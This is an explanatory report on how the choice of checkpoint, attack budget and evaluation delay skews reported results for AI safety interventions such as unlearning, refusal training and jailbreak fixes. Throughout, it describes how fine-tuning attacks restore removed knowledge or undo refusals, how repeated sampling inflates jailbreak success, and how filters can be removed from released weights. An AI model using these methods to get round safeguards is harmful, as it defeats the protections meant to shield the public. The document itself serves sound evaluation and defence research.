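# How the choice of checkpoint, step count and evaluation delay shapes the reported success of AI safety interventions

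## Safety interventions and the moments at which they are tested

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model, or to the system around it, meant to make the model safer. Researchers make the change, test the model and publish a score. The score describes one moment, meaning a particular saved copy of the model, tested after a certain amount of tampering and a certain time after the change. Testing at another moment can give quite a different score, sometimes turning a success into a failure. The choice of moment is therefore part of the evidence for any claim that an intervention worked, and the people who built the intervention usually make that choice.

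### Steps and checkpoints

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. In each training step, the computer gives the model a small batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions are, and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. Developers repeat this for a very long time on an enormous collection of text (pretraining), then for a much shorter time on chosen material (fine-tuning). Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

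Fine-tuning can be very short. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) taught models facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs per author. They made five passes through the data in batches of 32 pairs, which works out at 625 steps. That was enough for the models to answer most of the questions. Unlearning 20 of those authors, with the same batch size and number of passes, takes only about 63 steps. Because a step on 64 examples uses twice the data of a step on 32, a step count doesn't show how much data was used unless the batch size is also reported.

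### Unlearning, refusal training and jailbreak fixes

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training rewards the responses that people prefer. This changes how the model tends to respond to harmful requests without removing the knowledge it already had.

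A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. A jailbreak fix can be more refusal training with the new wording among the examples, a filter on requests or answers, or a change to the model's standing instructions. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can download them can run the model without the filter.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or data from a model while keeping its other abilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this is useful for safety because even a successful jailbreak cannot extract what the model does not know. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the forget set, so that each step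 makes the model worse at those texts. It also tends to make the model worse at everything else, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Maini and colleagues saw models start to produce gibberish after only two passes.

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the word should be reserved for methods that promise a model nearly indistinguishable from one that never trained on a precisely specified set of data. This definition excludes refusal training and filters. It also excludes most of what safety researchers call unlearning, because "dangerous biology" is a topic and not a list of documents. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples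 stand for, which is what most safety work aims to do.

### The model that never saw the data

Both proposals compare the unlearned model with the same ideal reference, a model trained from scratch in the same way on the training data D without the forget set F (the material to be removed). Unlearning succeeds when the models it produces are close enough, on some stated measure of distance, to the models such retraining would produce. The comparison is between two distributions of models, because training with a different random seed gives slightly different weights.

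Checking that an unlearned model can no longer answer questions about the forget set is not enough, because a model that never saw that data may still answer some of them. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset full of circles, from which two circles and a star are removed. A model retrained on the rest still gets the missing circles right, because it learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. An unlearned model that fails on all three has therefore forgotten too much. Similarly, a model that refuses every question on the subject may score as perfect forgetting while hardly resembling the retrained model used as the reference.

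The reference model is also needed to interpret timing in relearning tests, which fine-tune an unlearned model to see whether it picks up the removed knowledge again. Given enough steps on the right text, any model can learn that material, including a reference that never knew it. The important result is therefore whether the unlearned model learns it sooner than the reference does. This comparison is clearer in benign relearning, where the fine-tuning data does not contain the removed content, so the reference cannot learn it from that data.

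*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls comparison with a retrained model the gold standard of classical unlearning, but computationally infeasible for modern language models. Yoon and colleagues accept this in their position paper and ask for the best available substitute, clearly labelled: a model with only the fine-tuning stage retrained, a smaller retrained model, or the last checkpoint from before training on the forget set. They also address the objection that nobody may want to deploy a retrained model, since it can invent answers where it lacks facts, or give the "forgotten" answer because the same fact appeared elsewhere in its data. They reply that removing the influence of data and guaranteeing that a model does not give the answer are separate goals. That seems right, but it is a problem for safety uses of the method. A developer worried about weapons wants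 the model not to give dangerous information, and matching a retrained model would not be enough if that model could still help.

### What the scores measure

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry), and the current version has 3,668. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, but leave out the most sensitive material. Each has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, and an unlearning method aims to lower accuracy to that level. Li and colleagues used their own method, CUT, to lower the biology score of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%.

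A broken model would also score 25% on WMDP, so researchers pair it with a test of general ability, most often MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) treats the two as the standard metrics and adds a third, the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreaking methods can get from the unlearned model. Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0% after unlearning, but its accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, which the method was supposed to leave alone, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

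Unlike WMDP, TOFU, the benchmark built on the 200 invented authors, has a retrained reference. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning, so producing a "retain model" that was never trained on the forgotten ones takes only one more short fine-tuning run. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question in the set, Maini and colleagues compute the probability the model assigns to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. They then test whether the unlearned model's values and the retain model's could come from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting, though strictly it means only that the test did not find a difference. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models, and Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*,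 still relied on both TOFU and WMDP in September 2026.

Recovery on TOFU can be measured more simply. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, ask the fine-tuned model for the full names of forgotten authors and calculate the share of answers that contain the exact name.

For refusal training and jailbreak fixes, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers routinely cite this rate as evidence that a mitigation improved safety. The rate depends heavily on who judges the answers. It also depends heavily on how many tries each request gets, because a request normally counts as fulfilled if any try succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each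 try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

They also tested this on Llama 2, which fulfilled none of 50 plainly worded harmful requests in their main benchmark. When they sampled the same model 100 times per request, without changing the wording, the attack success rate was 50% according to a language-model judge and 100% according to a check that only looks for refusal phrases. Some of those answers were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% is surely too high and the 50% may be too.

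### Three choices behind one score

Every result of this kind depends on three choices, which together make up the reporting window. The checkpoint is the saved copy of the treated model that the evaluator tests. The attack budget is the steps, data, compute or attempts that the evaluator allows for undoing or bypassing the safeguard. The evaluation delay is the time or the length of conversation between the intervention and the test.

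In a hypothetical example, a developer uses unlearning to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model that scores 65% on the WMDP biology questions. The developer runs the unlearning for 500 steps and saves three checkpoints. The numbers below are invented.

| Choice | Setting | WMDP biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (no attack, tested at once) | step 100 | 44% |
| | step 300 | 27% |
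| | step 500 | 33% |
| Attack budget (step-300 checkpoint, tested at once) | 50 fine-tuning steps | 30% |
| | 500 fine-tuning steps | 46% |
| | 5,000 fine-tuning steps | 62% |
| Evaluation delay (step-300 checkpoint, no fine-tuning) | six months after release | 38% |

The developer publishes the step-300 checkpoint at 27%, close to guessing. It is plausible that the score gets worse again by step 500. With two of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried, the model first forgot and lost much of its usefulness, then regained usefulness while the forgetting weakened. Having several stopping points to choose from is also ordinary. Li and colleagues searched over runs of 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 steps when tuning CUT, and they disclosed it.

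The result also depends on the attack budget, meaning the number of fine-tuning steps used to undo the intervention. Unlearning removed 38 percentage points, and 500 steps of fine-tuning restore 19 of them. The safeguard looks solid after 50 steps, but little of it is left after 5,000. The budget is a separate choice from the checkpoint, and Yoon and colleagues vary both in their relearning experiments, plotting recovery on a grid of unlearning steps against relearning steps, where a single published number corresponds to one cell.

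A six-month delay can matter even though weights do not change by themselves, because users find new ways to ask and a provider may compress the model to run it more cheaply. Yoon, Jun and No list compression among the harmless-looking changes that have exposed supposedly forgotten information. For a jailbreak fix, the delay may be only minutes, since a model that refuses in the first exchange may comply in the fortieth.

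Even this small example allows 24 different reports, because there are three checkpoints, four budgets (including zero) and two delays. A developer who looks at several before deciding which to publish is doing post-hoc window selection, which biases the published score even when every measurement is made honestly. Mismatched settings also distort comparisons between interventions. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to claiming that a new medical treatment beats an old one because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old one's three-year rate. They say that no competent trial would make that comparison, but that similar mismatches are common among attack success rates.

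### Bounded claims and unlimited ones

The "time horizon" of a safety claim is the period over which the claim is supposed to hold. This differs from the phrase's usual meaning in work on AI capabilities, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete.

A claim that a safeguard withstands an attack for a limited number of steps can still be useful. Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating informs buyers, though nobody takes it to mean that the safe cannot be opened. "Survives 500 steps of this attack" is the same kind of claim. It can be true even if the safeguard breaks at step 600, and another team can check it if the researchers report the attack's data and settings and the score that counts as broken. They can do better by reporting the hitting time,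 which is the number of steps the attack needs to reach that score.

The claim that "the knowledge is gone" covers every attack, budget and delay, so no finite set of tests can establish it. It is false if even one attack recovers the knowledge.

Authors easily slide from a result measured over a set number of steps to a general claim. Li and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak search on two prompts against a model treated with CUT. The search broke the untreated model within 50 steps, while the treated model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. This is a respectable result, limited to those prompts and that number of steps. Elsewhere in the paper, after failing to extract the missing answers from the model's internal states, they write that CUT's alteration "prevents the recall of the unlearned information". But when they fine-tuned another treated model on cybersecurity text, its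 cybersecurity score recovered. They report this openly, and their main concern was companies that don't release their model weights. The recovery contradicts the general claim but is consistent with the 2,500-step result.

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR, a method for making unlearning withstand later fine-tuning, resists 28 test attacks for up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues chose TAR as a case study partly because its threat model and failure conditions were explicit, so an outside team could test the claim under the stated conditions.

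## Theory: why choosing the moment of measurement changes the result

Even a claim with explicit limits, such as "survives 500 steps of this attack", can be biased by post-hoc window selection, which means choosing the moment to report after seeing the results. Every measurement includes some random error, so the best of several results tends to overstate the intervention's success, even if it works equally well at every moment tested. If it really works better at some moments than at others, the choice can also determine which of two methods appears safer, and more careful measurement doesn't prevent this.

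### Selection bias among equal checkpoints

Suppose refusal training produces ten checkpoints, each of which would fulfil exactly 20% of the harmful requests in a very large pool. The developer tests each checkpoint on its own random sample of 100 requests from that pool. For a true rate p and n requests, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so about two thirds of the measured rates fall between 16% and 24%.

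The developer then reports the checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the lowest of ten readings is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) includes a table that gives the expected highest of ten errors as 0.487 times the square root of their total variance. For ten errors of equal variance, that is 0.487 × √10 = 1.54 standard deviations, and by symmetry the lowest error is on average equally far below zero. The reported rate is therefore on average about 6.2 points too low, near 13.8%, although no checkpoint is better than any other.

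The same table gives the expected result for other numbers of checkpoints:

| Checkpoints to choose from (true rate 20%) | Expected lowest reading, 100 requests each | Expected lowest reading, 400 requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 18.9% |
| 5 | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 15.5% |

Most of the damage comes from the first few extra checkpoints. Four times as many requests halve the bias.

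Counts of fulfilled requests only approximately follow a bell curve. Viakhirev and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the effect of selection that holds for independent errors with any distribution. For ten equally noisy scores, the limit is 2.12 standard deviations, so the expected reported figure in the example could not fall below about 11.5%.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes the effect commonly called the winner's curse, in which the winner's observed performance is biased upwards because it was chosen for having the best score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the best of several noisy scores is, on average, at least as good as the best true value, and that the gap is widest when the candidates are tied, as with ten equally good checkpoints.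 The gap shrinks as the number of test items grows. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are often nearly tied, so conditions close to this worst case are realistic.

A developer can introduce a similar bias even with a single checkpoint by publishing only when the result looks good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score better. In one of their calculations, a change makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error, and the system keeps it only if the measured effect is positive, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement overstates the effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the harmful change is recorded as an improvement of about half a standard deviation.

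### Why shared prompts shrink the bias

Most developers would test all ten checkpoints on the same 100 prompts, which makes the bias smaller. If the sample happens to contain many requests that are easy to refuse, all ten scores fall together, and only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints can change which score is lowest. Hu and Tang's model of selection divides the error in this way, into a shared error and a separate error for each candidate.

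Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, calculate how much correlated errors reduce the bias. If all true values are equal and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it halves, and the expected lowest reading rises from 13.8% to 16.9%. A correlation of that size is plausible because checkpoints saved a few steps apart have nearly the same weights and probably fail on many of the same prompts. A developer can estimate the correlation from the prompt-by-prompt results.

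Viakhirev and colleagues measured the difference on a 7-billion-parameter model in eight configurations, which varied the prompting and the randomness of its answers. They picked the configuration with the best score, using 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. The winner's reported score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 percentage points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own eight. Part of that gap comes from the smaller samples, since a score from eight questions is much noisier than one from 64. But a developer with a fixed supply of test questions has to choose between these two options, and sharing the questions did better in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to judge.

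A lucky sample can still bias the score when all ten measurements use the same 100 prompts. If those prompts are unusually easy to refuse, all ten rates are too low, including the one the paper reports.

### What a held-out set removes

Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another, the held-out set, removes selection bias. The held-out prompts were not used to choose the checkpoint, so its expected score on them is its true rate, 20% in the example.

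Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, prove this for a setting where a noisy judge scores every candidate several times. They also prove that if the selection uses all the available scores, no single formula applied to those scores can give an exactly unbiased estimate of the winner's value for every possible pattern of errors. One fresh score for the winner makes an unbiased estimate possible. An evaluator with no fresh data can still use a method such as Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction", which adjusts the uncertainty stated for the winner and allows for any dependence between the candidates.

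In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) took 75 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and commonsense questions, split the test questions into halves, and chose each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half. The chosen checkpoint beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval from −0.22 to +0.34). Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from selecting and scoring the checkpoint on the same questions. The questions tested ability rather than safety, but the same statistics apply to refusals.

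Held-out scores are right on average, but a single score can still be off by chance. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions of a system on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. In the example, the score on a held-out set of 100 prompts still has a standard deviation of 4 points, so it can still come out at 14% by chance.

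A held-out set also stops being held out once the developer sees the result and picks a different checkpoint because of it. Hu and Tang's systems repeatedly used one small set of items to decide which changes to keep. With 16 items, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out items, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points higher.

Testing on fresh prompts doesn't correct for luck in the training itself. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures how much benchmark scores jump between the last checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks with large jumps also tend to give different scores when researchers repeat the training with other random starting weights or another order of data. A checkpoint saved when the attack success rate briefly dips may really be safer than its neighbours, and a held-out set will confirm it. A developer who releases that checkpoint can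 fairly report its score. But another team that follows the same recipe and stops at the same step has no reason to expect the same dip, so the score overstates the method's effect. Only repeated training runs can correct for this overstatement.

### Curves that cross

So far the checkpoints have been equally good, and only noise has separated them. A different problem arises when the true values change with the number of steps. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes two safeguarded models in order to undo their refusals, and measures the attack success rate at two points (the numbers are invented):

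| Fine-tuning steps | Method A | Method B | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 15% | A |
| 500 | 80% | 40% | B |

A paper that stops at 50 steps correctly reports that A is three times as safe as B, while a paper that stops at 500 correctly reports that B is twice as safe as A. These two measurements alone don't show at which step the ranking changes. The rates cross at step 140 if they rise linearly between the measurements, but at about step 79 if they rise in proportion to the logarithm of the step count.

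Using more test prompts does not solve this problem. With 100 prompts per measurement, A's ten-point lead at step 50 has a standard error of about 4 points, so some of the lead could be due to chance. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, and the evaluator can be practically certain that A is safer at step 50 and that B is safer at step 500. Testing on held-out prompts would confirm both results.

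Averaging over the curve still requires someone to choose where the curve ends. In the straight-line version, starting from step 50, A has the better average if the curve ends before step 230, and B does if it ends later.

The best step at which to measure depends on who the developer expects to fine-tune the model and for how long. A company that lets customers run short fine-tuning jobs on its own servers might reasonably care most about step 50. A developer who publishes the weights has to consider step 500 and well beyond. Either can defend its choice if it made it before seeing which method performed better.

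### Two maxima that are not equivalent

Developers who report their best checkpoint and evaluators who report peak recovery (the highest recovery at any step within a fixed attack budget) are both picking an extreme value. A developer might object that the evaluator is cherry-picking too.

The complaint fails because the developer has to commit to one copy of the model before any attack begins, while the attacker chooses later. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that, after the release, the attacker sets the length of the fine-tuning, the data, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the schedule. An attacker who saves copies along the way can keep whichever works best. If recovery peaks at step 300 and has declined by step 1,000, the attacker can use the copy from step 300, and a report on step 1,000 alone would understate the danger. The paper also repeats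 earlier advice to check that doubling the length of an attack does not raise its success, since few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

Noise still biases the evaluator's figure for peak recovery, but in the opposite direction, against the defence. Suppose the true attack success rate is 20% at each of ten attack steps, and the evaluator tests each step on 100 separate prompts. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 26.2% on average. The theorem of de la Pena and colleagues applies to this maximum as much as to the developer's.

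An evaluator can reduce the problem by finding the worst step on one set of prompts and scoring it again on a fresh set. The fresh score has no selection bias for that step, but recovery may truly peak at a different step. On average, the fresh score therefore lies at or slightly below the true peak, which favours the defence. This underestimate can be much smaller than the overestimate from reporting the raw peak. In the MMLU-Pro test with 64 shared questions, the winner's reported score was 3.1 points above the best true accuracy, while its own true accuracy was only 0.4 points below the best. An evaluator could publish both the raw peak and the fresh score, since the true peak lies between them on average.

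### Hitting time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define hitting time, the number of steps an attack needs to reach a stated level, as

τ = the smallest t ≥ 0 for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε, or infinity if there is no such t.

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t steps of the attack, and L is the loss, the average error on the data the attacker wants the model to learn. The model counts as broken when the loss falls to the threshold ε. E is an average over the random parts of the attack, such as the order of the data. The definition also includes the attack protocol, which specifies the weights the attacker trains, the optimiser, the step sizes and how the data is sampled. The hitting time therefore depends on both the model and the attack. For a family of attacks, the relevant figure is the hitting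 time of the fastest one.

The average matters because a single noisy run can cross the threshold by luck and then fall back, so using the first crossing in one run tends to give a hitting time that is too short.

The choice of threshold can also change which method looks more durable. In the straight-line version of the crossing example, method A reaches a 30% attack success rate at step 200 and method B at step 320, so B looks more durable. With a 10% threshold, A looks more durable, because it reaches the threshold at step 80, while B has passed it by step 50.

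Rosati and colleagues include a model simple enough to work out by hand. It has one parameter, θ, and its output is θ. The harmful answer is 1, and the loss is ½(θ − 1)². A model that never learned the answer has θ = 0 and a loss of 0.5. Each fine-tuning step moves θ by a fraction γ, the step size, of the remaining distance to 1. After s steps the remaining distance is (1 − γ)ˢ, and the loss is 0.5 × (1 − γ)²ˢ. For a starting loss L₀, the hitting time is

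τ = log(L₀/ε) / (−2 log(1 − γ)), rounded up to a whole step.

If ε = 0.005, the remaining distance is 0.1 and the numerator is log(100), about 4.605. With a step size of 0.1, the denominator is 0.2107 and the attack needs 22 steps. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers the denominator to 0.0201 and raises the number of steps needed to 230.

The model, the data and the threshold are the same in both cases, and the tenfold difference comes from the step size, which the attacker controls. A developer who tested only the smaller step size could truthfully report that the safeguard survived 100 steps, because the loss is still about 0.067 at that point. A step count therefore means little without the attack's settings. In real networks, a larger step size doesn't always make an attack faster, because training can become unstable, so evaluators usually have to try several. In one experiment, Rosati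 and colleagues ran each attack at three step sizes and reported the fastest.

### Why removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the amount of information a released model contains about harmful material cannot, on its own, guarantee that an attacker will need any useful minimum number of training steps. They use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another, which is zero when the two are statistically independent. Their result implies that a developer can't replace testing many attacks with a demonstration that the model contains no information about the material, even though one might expect teaching it from scratch to take a long time.

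Part of the argument is that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. If a network multiplies a signal by one weight and then by another, doubling the first and halving the second leaves every output unchanged. But fine-tuning adjusts the weights separately, and the size of each adjustment depends on how the multiplication is split between them. So two versions of a model can give identical answers, and reveal identical information, yet relearn at different speeds. A guarantee derived from information alone would have to set the same minimum hitting time for all such versions, and that minimum cannot exceed the hitting time of the version that relearns fastest.

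Two versions of the one-parameter model can contain the same information about a harmful example but relearn it at different speeds. Suppose the model trains on one harmful example, whose answer is +1 or −1, and nine harmless examples, whose answer is 0, and each step moves θ halfway towards the answer. If the harmful example comes last, θ ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the nine harmless steps shrink θ to about +0.001 or −0.001. The weights contain the same information in both cases, because the sign of θ gives the harmful answer exactly. But fine-tuning at step size 0.1 takes 16 steps to reach the threshold if the harmful example came last and 22 if it came first, as many as for a model that never saw the example.

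In the opposite case, the information is absent but the hitting time is short, which is worse for the developer. Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the correct answer equal X, and let the model output a × X. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and its mutual information with the answer is zero. The loss is ½(a − 1)². A single fine-tuning step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1 and brings the loss to zero, so the hitting time is one step. Therefore, no general guarantee for models with zero information can ensure a hitting time of more than one step against a class of attacks that includes this one.

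With two parameters, the model's output becomes a × b × X. The releases a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0 both output only zeros and have the same information content. One step of the same attack restores the correct answers from the first release. The attack never restores them from the second, because changing either parameter alone has no effect on the output, so the computed adjustment is zero.

These examples are deliberately extreme, and Rosati and colleagues do not conclude that filtering training data or unlearning is useless. Either may slow an attack. But a guarantee requires assumptions about how the attack changes the model, and the information measure does not provide them. There is also some evidence from trained networks. After an unlearning procedure on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, relearning took 280 steps. When the researchers rewrote the weights without changing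 any outputs, relearning took 25 steps. That comparison used a single random seed, but they report a related effect in a rescaling experiment on much larger models trained with filtered data.

### Runs that end before the safeguard breaks

Many evaluations use up their budget without breaking the safeguard, a result statisticians call right-censored. The same happens in a medical trial with patients who are still alive at the end, because the researchers know they survived at least that long but not how much longer they will live. If an attack has not broken the safeguard by step 500, its hitting time is above 500. Entering it as 500 in an average, or leaving the run out, makes the safeguard look weaker than it was in that test.

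A more serious mistake is to treat the bound as a property of the safeguard. Rosati and colleagues trained a small layer on top of Pythia-160M, a language model whose weights they kept fixed, to sort news articles into four topics. The layer's output started at zero for every article, so it revealed nothing about the topic. They varied the strength of the signal entering the layer while keeping the step size at 0.1 and the budget at 500 steps. At full strength, the layer reached 70% accuracy after a median of one step. At 2% strength, it took 306 steps. At 1.5% strength, none of the five runs reached 70% within the budget.

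Weakening the signal in this setup is mathematically the same as reducing the step size. An evaluator who raised the step size to compensate would get the full-strength run back, with its median of one step, even though a results page would show the last version as hundreds of times more resistant than the first. The researchers also included a control with a signal of zero, which has the same "> 500" entry as the last version. In the control, however, the attack could run forever without success, because the computed adjustment is always zero. They add that even this is not resistance to other ways of changing the weights.

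Testing more attacks can lower the number of steps that a safety intervention is reported to withstand against a whole class of attacks, but cannot raise it. If one attack succeeds in 22 steps, the number can be no higher than 22, however many other attacks have failed.

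## Experiments on which training checkpoint is reported

Researchers can save several checkpoints from one run and test each to see whether a checkpoint scored well by chance or because the model really changed during training. The differences between checkpoints are large and mostly real in the unlearning runs described here, but small and due more to chance in ordinary fine-tuning.

### One unlearning run measured at four points

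A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can leak removed knowledge in its reasoning or its answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured both in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*. They taught DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the biographies of 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase. They then tried to remove this knowledge with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is similar to gradient ascent but gentler, because its updates shrink as the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text. To test for leaks, they gave the model the first six words of each phrase and checked whether the whole phrase appeared in the reasoning and in the answer.

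Before unlearning, it appeared in both the reasoning and the answer every time, and the model answered 43 of 60 unrelated general-knowledge questions correctly. The gap below is the share of reasoning that leaks it minus the share of answers that do, calculated before rounding.

| Unlearning steps | Phrase in answer | Phrase in reasoning | Gap | Gap, second seed | General knowledge (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
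| 100 | 88% | 87% | −0.02 | −0.10 | 37 |
| 400 | 73% | 85% | +0.12 | +0.08 | 29 |
| 800 | 68% | 85% | +0.17 | +0.03 | 28 |
| 1,600 | 60% | 83% | +0.23 | +0.18 | 28 |

A paper on an experiment that ended at 100 steps would report that the reasoning leaks no more than the answer, but continuing to 1,600 steps would reveal a substantial leak that answer-only tests miss. Chance does not explain the difference, because the 95% interval for the gap between reasoning and answer leakage runs from −0.12 to +0.08 at 100 steps and from +0.13 to +0.35 at 1,600.

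Only part of this result repeated with the second seed. The gap at 1,600 steps is again clearly positive, with an interval from +0.05 to +0.32. But the gap did not grow steadily this time, and the intervals at 400 and 800 steps include zero.

The gap grew because the share of answers containing the phrase fell by 28 percentage points, while the share of reasoning containing it hardly changed. The researchers had applied the unlearning only to the answers, so the training did not directly target the reasoning. At 1,600 steps, the phrase appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 14 cases. In 12 of them, the answer only repeated the six words from the prompt.

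Li and colleagues warn that such a gap does not by itself prove that the model has a hidden memory. Using the same 1,600-step weights, they replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence and let it answer from there. The share of answers with the phrase fell from 60% to 37% in the first run and rose from 68% to 100% in the second. The second model could still produce every phrase, although the ordinary test would have counted about a third of them as forgotten. At the same checkpoint, a small change in the test procedure changed the result as much as 1,500 steps of unlearning had.

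The general-knowledge results make it hard to choose a good stopping point. Most of the loss of general knowledge came in the first 400 steps, and some of the wrong answers were names of the invented authors, including one given as the largest mammal. Stopping at 100 steps would have preserved much of the model's knowledge, but 88% of the answers at that point still contained the phrase.

### Why gradient ascent's zeros show collapse

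The researchers also tried gradient ascent on the same model. After 100 steps the result was similar to NPO's, with the phrase appearing in 87–88% of answers and of reasoning. From 400 steps on, the phrase did not appear in the answers or the reasoning for any of the 360 test prompts. Taken at face value, these figures show that gradient ascent removed the phrase completely, a much better result than NPO's.

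The test only checks for particular words, so a model that can no longer write sensible text also scores zero. Li and colleagues interpret the zeros as collapse, a known failure of gradient ascent that NPO was designed to avoid. The pattern supports this interpretation, because selectively removing 60 authors should not eliminate every correct response in both places at once, particularly when NPO left the reasoning almost untouched. A model that had never seen the authors would also score zero on these phrases, but it would still write normally and answer other questions. Testing the same gradient-ascent checkpoints on general knowledge would measure the damage directly.

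Gradient ascent's gap of zero at 400 steps is also meaningless, because both of the scores being compared are zero. NPO's gap of −0.02 at 100 steps, by contrast, came from a model that still leaked nearly everything. A chart of the gap alone would make both failures look like successes. Any useful stopping point for gradient ascent would lie between steps 100 and 400, where the study has no measurements.

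### Does choosing beat keeping the last checkpoint?

Unlearning can change a model drastically within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes it less, so chance accounts for more of any difference between checkpoints. When Chang and colleagues tested their selected checkpoints on fresh questions, nearly all of the apparent 1.33-point gain disappeared. They also asked whether careful selection is any better than keeping the last checkpoint.

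The researchers used models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for about 250 steps or for 756. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Because the runs were already complete, they could vary the selection rule while keeping the checkpoints and test questions the same.

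They compared three rules for picking a checkpoint. The accuracy rule picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers on a separate set of validation questions. The agreement rule finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives those answers most often, so it needs no answer key. The loss rule picks the checkpoint with the lowest average error in predicting the text of the correct answers. The table gives the results for 60 mathematics runs in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

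| Selection rule | Gain from using about 310 validation examples instead of 32 | Gain over the loss rule | Gain over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

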